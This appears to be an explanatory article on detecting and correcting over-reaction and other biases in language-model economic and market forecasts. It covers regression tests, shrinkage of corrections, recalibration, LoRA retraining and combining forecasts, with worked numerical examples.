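Short-term questions give results by far the fastest, but the true revisions are small, so sampling noise can dominate the slope. Biases may also depend on the horizon. In Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment, people over-reacted more when forecasting further ahead. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that performance in an evaluation may not carry over to real forecasting.

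Adding more models does little to increase the effective sample size. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament live. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, so their errors must have overlapped heavily.

The times in the table also assume that the forecaster stays the same, but developers often replace a model within months. One year of forecasts for 16 related monthly series gives about 40 independent observations, enough to detect only correlations above about 0.44. ChatGPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's latest model when Alam and colleagues set up their study in April 2024, but was long out of date when they published it in January 2026. Combining several versions in one record would help only if they shared the same bias, and the drift in GPT's answers about UK inflation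 is a reason to doubt that they do. Researchers can keep an open model unchanged for as long as they like, although it will depend increasingly on search as its knowledge ages.

### Live records that could support the tests

The most suitable record so far is LiveMacroEval, the public benchmark described in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* Its models forecast 16 US indicators every hour until the official release, so researchers can calculate revisions to forecasts of the same outcome. The results for November 2025 to March 2026 include hundreds of thousands of forecasts but only about 80 outcomes. With c = 0.25, those outcomes are equivalent to roughly 17 independent observations, so a test would be likely to detect only a correlation of about 0.7 or more.

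In a later trial on the same benchmark, in July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts may have moved too far from the professional consensus. They differed from it by 0.97 on average, measured in units of each indicator's usual surprise, while the actual figures differed from it by 0.62. The model was on the correct side of the consensus 38% of the time. When a team of agents built on the same model checked one another's work, the average difference from the consensus fell to 0.26 and the share on the correct side rose to 54%. Two months of releases are too few to establish a bias, and this comparison measures how far the model departed from other people's forecasts, not how it revised its own.

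Alam and colleagues have put all their live prompts and answers online. The forecast horizons overlap as they do in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but the forecasts barely change and all come from one model without search.

Other live benchmarks collect outcomes faster. Besides ForecastBench, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes FutureX, which covers events due within a week, and Polymarket-Sim, which each day takes 30 events due the next day. *ForecastGym* (2026) presents a benchmark that researchers can run live or replay.

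The error-on-revision regression needs forecast revisions. A benchmark with horizons of several weeks could provide them by repeating each question a week later, drawing several answers each time and storing every answer with the exact model version.

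## How should a test result change the use of a forecast?

The error-on-revision regression estimates the error that typically follows a revision, so a user can add that estimate to the next forecast:

new forecast = forecast + a + b × revision

Suppose a = 0, b = 0.4, and a model raises its inflation forecast from 2.0% to 3.0%. The revision is +1.0 percentage point, so the corrected forecast is 3.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 3.4%. If b were −0.4, the corrected forecast would be 2.6%.

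### How much of the correction to apply

The true b may differ from the estimate, so the full correction can do harm. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) gives a simple way to see this. If a forecast has an error e and the user moves it by D, its squared error falls by

2 × e × D − D²

The first term lowers the squared error when the move is in the right direction, and the second raises it for any move. In the example, D is 0.4. If inflation turns out to be 3.6%, e is 0.6 and the squared error falls by 0.32. If inflation turns out to be 3.1%, e is 0.1 and the squared error rises by 0.08, even though the user moved the forecast in the right direction. A move reduces the squared error only if the original error has the same sign as the move and is more than half as large.

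Users can limit the harm by shrinking b towards zero. Suppose the estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.3, and the true slopes for similar forecasts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The user should then multiply the estimate by

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.3²) = 1/2

The numerator is the variance of the true slopes, and the denominator adds the variance of the estimate. This gives b = 0.2 and a forecast of 3.2%. The expected error of the original forecast is now 0.2, so moving to 3.2% lowers the expected squared error by 0.04. Moving to 3.4% lowers it by 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0, so the full correction is no better on average than leaving the forecast at 3.0%.

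*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies the same idea to ForecastBench, whose questions come from nine sources. It estimates one correction for all the questions plus a separate adjustment for each source, with a penalty that pulls the adjustments towards zero.

Eva and Winkler tested the correction in real time on professional forecasts for three quarters ahead. They set *a* to zero and did not shrink *b*.

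| Consensus forecast | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | +25% |
| Real GDP growth | +12% |
| GDP price inflation | +2% |
| Consumer price inflation | −1.5% |
| Housing starts | −5% |
| Federal funds rate | −20% |

The unemployment result is a warning because Angeletos and colleagues had found similar slopes for unemployment over the full period and after 1984. The pandemic probably explains much of the loss of accuracy. Eva and Winkler describe how forecasters cut their growth forecasts in 2020 and the correction lowered them further, but the economy then recovered faster than even the original forecasts implied.

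Estimating the constant a as well can make the corrected forecast less accurate. For individual forecasts of GDP price inflation, a correction based on revisions lowered the squared error by 0.7%, but adding a constant made the error clearly larger than with no correction. The exception was interest rates, for which a constant alone reduced the squared error by 6% to 40%. It is safer to leave a at zero unless there is strong evidence of a steady average error.

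### Why significance is the wrong threshold

A correction can be likely to improve a forecast even when a significance test does not rule out b = 0. The full correction reduces the expected squared error if the true b is larger, in absolute value, than the standard error of its estimate. Half the correction reduces it if the true b is more than about 0.6 standard errors from zero. Significance at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a user who corrects forecasts only after a significant result will miss many useful corrections.

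*Debiasing forecasts* (Goodwin and Lawton, 2003) used a simulation to study when to correct biased forecasts. Correcting them only when the bias was statistically significant made them less accurate than always correcting them, according to *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* (Armstrong, 2007). The simulation met the test's assumptions, but Eva and Winkler's results show that real biases change, so always making a partial correction is a reasonable compromise. *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (Manski, 2019) makes a similar case for choosing treatments by their expected consequences instead of by hypothesis tests.

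A statistically significant bias can also be too small to matter. With 50,000 forecasts, a slope of 0.02 might be significant, but correcting for it would change the forecast in the example only from 3.00% to 3.02%.

An insignificant bias can still have a large effect on a decision. Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. For every Friday from January 2025 they gave it the week's headlines and asked whether the Nasdaq-100 share index would close lower four weeks later. Jev's probabilities averaged 48%, but the index fell in only 38% of cases. They corrected this with a formula that uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

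new log-odds = log-odds of forecast − average log-odds of forecasts so far + log-odds of base rate

The base rate, about 36.5%, is the share of four-week periods since 1990 in which the index had fallen. The formula works like the constant a, but keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. If past forecasts average 48%, a forecast of 52% becomes about 40%.

Before the correction, Jev's mean squared error was 0.247, compared with 0.235 for always giving the base rate. The difference was not significant (p = 0.55), so someone who relied on significance would not have corrected the forecasts. Zając and Dyrek then simulated an investor who used a formula to turn the probability of a fall into an amount to invest. With Jev's original forecasts, the investor held an average of 1% in an index fund and earned 3.1% a year. With the corrected forecasts, the investor held 98% and earned 14.5%. The difference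 in returns is only an illustration, because the market rose over these 88 weeks and the original forecasts would have done better if it had fallen.

### When a biased forecast is better

Rejecting every model that fails a bias test can mean choosing a less accurate one, because mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. Suppose one model is unbiased and its errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, so its mean squared error is 1. Another model's forecasts are half a point too low on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, so its mean squared error is only 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. If the bias is stable, adding half a point to each of the second model's forecasts lowers its mean squared error to 0.36.

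The same trade-off justifies partial corrections. They leave some bias in the forecast, but a poorly estimated full correction can add more variance than the bias it removes.

A forecast's usefulness for a decision can also depend on which events it gets right. Zając and Dyrek used a statistical model that estimates whether the market is in a calm or a turbulent period. Recalibrating its probabilities reduced their average calibration error from 0.031 to 0.014. But from 1999 to 2026, a portfolio based on the original probabilities earned 12.2% a year, while one based on the recalibrated probabilities earned 10.3%. The original model was good at identifying periods when large falls were likely, and recalibration weakened those warnings. The evidence is limited because even the original model's risk-adjusted advantage over holding the index fund could be due to chance.

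### Retraining the model

Gao and colleagues changed Qwen3-32B itself, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain only 160,000 numbers. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. Training then adjusts only A and B. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars. Leaving W unchanged should help the model keep its other abilities, but the researchers don't report testing them.

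In a controlled setting, the researchers trained the model on the best possible forecasts for 128 simulated series at each of six levels of persistence. Its forecasts for new series no longer showed significant over-reaction when forecast errors were regressed on forecast revisions.

The forecasts improved less evenly than the slopes suggest. At ρ = 0, the best forecast is always zero. Training reduced the standard deviation of the forecasts for the next value from 18.9 to 4.0, but the two-step forecasts, for the value after that, still had a standard deviation of 12.1 and averaged 6.0. The regression hardly reflects this failure, because the two-step forecast affects only the revision. Two unrelated forecasts with standard deviations of 4.0 and 12.1 would give a slope of only about −0.10.

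Nobody knows the best possible forecast for real stocks, so the researchers trained the model on actual next-month returns. They trained it on returns from 2001 to 2011, used returns from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024.

| | Before training | After training | Actual returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after a 10-point higher return last month | +3.9 points | −1.2 points | −0.5 points |
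| Monthly average | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 points | 2.2 points | 8.9 points |
| Slope of actual returns on forecasts | −0.07 | 0.14 | |

Training removed the extrapolation, even in years the model had not trained on. The slope in the last row also turned significantly positive, so higher forecasts tended to precede higher returns. But a good forecast would have a slope of 1, and the trained model predicted reversals more than twice as large as the actual ones. Its forecasts also became too high, by 1.8 points a month.

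After training, the forecasts' mean squared error was a little under 10% higher than that of always predicting the average return, compared with about 25% higher before training. About half of the remaining gap came from the forecasts' new optimism, which could be removed by subtracting a constant from every forecast if the optimism were stable.

Gao and colleagues describe their method as generalizable. Others can repeat the procedure with new data, but the researchers tested each trained model only on new examples of the task it was trained on. The simulated series had the same six levels of persistence as in training, and the stocks were again those of large US companies. A model that has learned to expect last month's winners to fall back would make the opposite mistake in a market where they keep rising. The improvement might therefore not carry over to a different market or task.

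### Choosing a remedy

| Option | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the output | A clean record, or a known base rate | The bias may change |
| Change the prompt | A few trial prompts | Much of the bias may remain |
| Retrain the model | Many good example answers and access to the parameters | New biases, or failure on other tasks |
| Blend with a statistical forecast | A second forecast with different errors | Badly estimated weights |
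| Don't use the forecast | A simple alternative, such as a historical average | Losing useful information |

Simple output corrections work best when outcomes are scarce. A base-rate correction lowered the mean squared error of Jev's forecasts from 0.247 to 0.236. Platt scaling and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step-shaped curve) were fitted to at most 87 overlapping outcomes, and both made the forecasts less accurate than the base rate.

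A correction borrowed from another study may also fail. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used a fixed version of Platt scaling from earlier work. It multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns a forecast of 60% into about 67%. The correction raised the mean squared error by 1.7%. Alur and colleagues found that Platt scaling improved their forecasts, but they note that it pushes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% further in the wrong direction.

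Fitting the correction to the task can work much better. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the mean squared error by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models not trained for the task, but by at most 0.007 for three models that were. The researchers treat these gains as an upper limit because they needed known outcomes from the same field to fit the correction.

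Changing the prompt takes little work, but the best prompts for stock forecasts removed only about a third of GPT-4o's extrapolation and two fifths of Qwen's. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) suggests a compromise between prompting and retraining, in which a small separate model adjusts the forecasts. This method was more accurate than Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

Combining forecasts has the longest record of success. Armstrong collected 30 comparisons in which combining reduced the error by an average of 12.5% relative to the typical forecast in the combination. If two forecasts each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has an error variance of 0.75. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compared combining language models with recalibrating each separately. The best recalibrated model matched the best combination of two models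 in only 2 of 16 groups.

Zając and Dyrek's blend of Jev with their statistical model did worse than the base rate. They had to estimate three parameters from a short record, and neither model could predict the market's direction. A plain average of the two forecasts avoids having to estimate parameters, but it can't add information that neither forecast contains.

Sometimes the best choice is not to use the model. Jev's corrected forecasts were about as accurate as the base rate and distinguished falls from rises no better than chance, so an investor could have used the base rate alone.

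### An order of checks

A user should first test whether the model remembers the outcomes, because a correction estimated from forecasts that rely on memory may be wrong for live forecasts. *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026) argues that researchers should also measure how much of a model's apparent success comes from memory.

Zając and Dyrek tested Jev's memory with pairs of statements about market events, one true and one false. For events in 2022, Jev gave the true statements a probability 88 points higher on average than the false ones. The gap was 21 to 45 points for late 2024 and close to zero for January and April 2025. Zając and Dyrek therefore used only forecasts from 2025 onwards.

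The user should next measure sampling noise by repeating identical requests, and decide whether to use single draws or averages. They should then run the bias test on the kind of forecast they chose, using clean data. Zając and Dyrek sent each request only once, so their study does not show how much Jev's answers to the same request vary.

After the bias test, the user chooses a correction, shrinks it if it is poorly estimated, and writes down the formula before seeing any new outcomes. The user then tests the correction on those outcomes by comparing the original forecast, the corrected one and a simple alternative. Jev's base-rate correction still needs this test because it was one of several that Zając and Dyrek tried on the same 88 weeks.

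The confirmation should use only figures that were available when each forecast was made. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) found that correcting survey forecasts helped less when the corrections used only errors the forecasters could already have observed.

### What a pass does not show

A test with few outcomes will miss most biases. Zając and Dyrek's 88 weeks contain only about 22 independent four-week outcomes, enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more. A range for the bias is therefore more useful than a pass or a fail. If b is estimated at 0.1 with a standard error of 0.3, the estimated bias is not statistically significant, but the 95% range runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, which easily includes the slope of 0.4 from the first example.

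Biases can also cancel out over a long record. *Are 'unbiased' forecasts really unbiased?* found that opposite errors in different states of the economy had concealed a bias in the Federal Reserve's forecasts. Ericsson's *Testing for and Estimating Arbitrarily Time-varying Forecast Bias* studied US government agencies' forecasts of federal debt from 1984 to 2012. Standard tests mostly found no bias, but a test that let the bias change at any date found large biases, particularly at turning points in the business cycle.

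A result applies only to the model version, prompt and type of question that the researcher tested. Developers reported that Jev was well calibrated on benchmark questions, but those questions had different base rates from market events. Zając and Dyrek asked Jev for the probability of a fall of more than 10%, based on headlines. Its answers averaged 24%, although such falls follow only about 4% of weeks. Other models may have other biases. Zhang (2026) notes that a study of stock-price forecasts found systematic differences between language models. Users should repeat the checks after any change of model or prompt.

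### When many people use the same forecast

Averaging across a group cancels most of the independent error but leaves a shared bias unchanged. If 1,000 investors make independent errors with a variance of 1, their average error has a variance of 0.001. But if they all rely on a forecast that is half a point too high, their average is also half a point too high.

Gao and colleagues warn that robo-advisers that use language models to forecast returns could encourage clients to chase rising prices. Earlier robo-advisers, which chose investments by fixed rules, made clients less likely to do this. Gao and colleagues also expect lenders that rely on extrapolating models to lend too freely in good times and too little in bad ones. According to Markus' Academy, Green also sees a risk when a language model interprets a conventional robo-adviser's recommendations for clients.

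Neither Gao and colleagues nor Green measured an effect on prices. The size of any such effect would depend on how many people act on the forecasts and how similar the models' forecasts are. In Chen and colleagues' market task, the other models' answers were fairly closely correlated with GPT-4o's, so using several models would only partly reduce the shared error.

Widespread use could also make an old correction wrong. If many investors buy the stocks a model favours, they push up prices immediately and reduce later gains. The forecasts would then be more over-optimistic than they were in the record used to estimate a and b.
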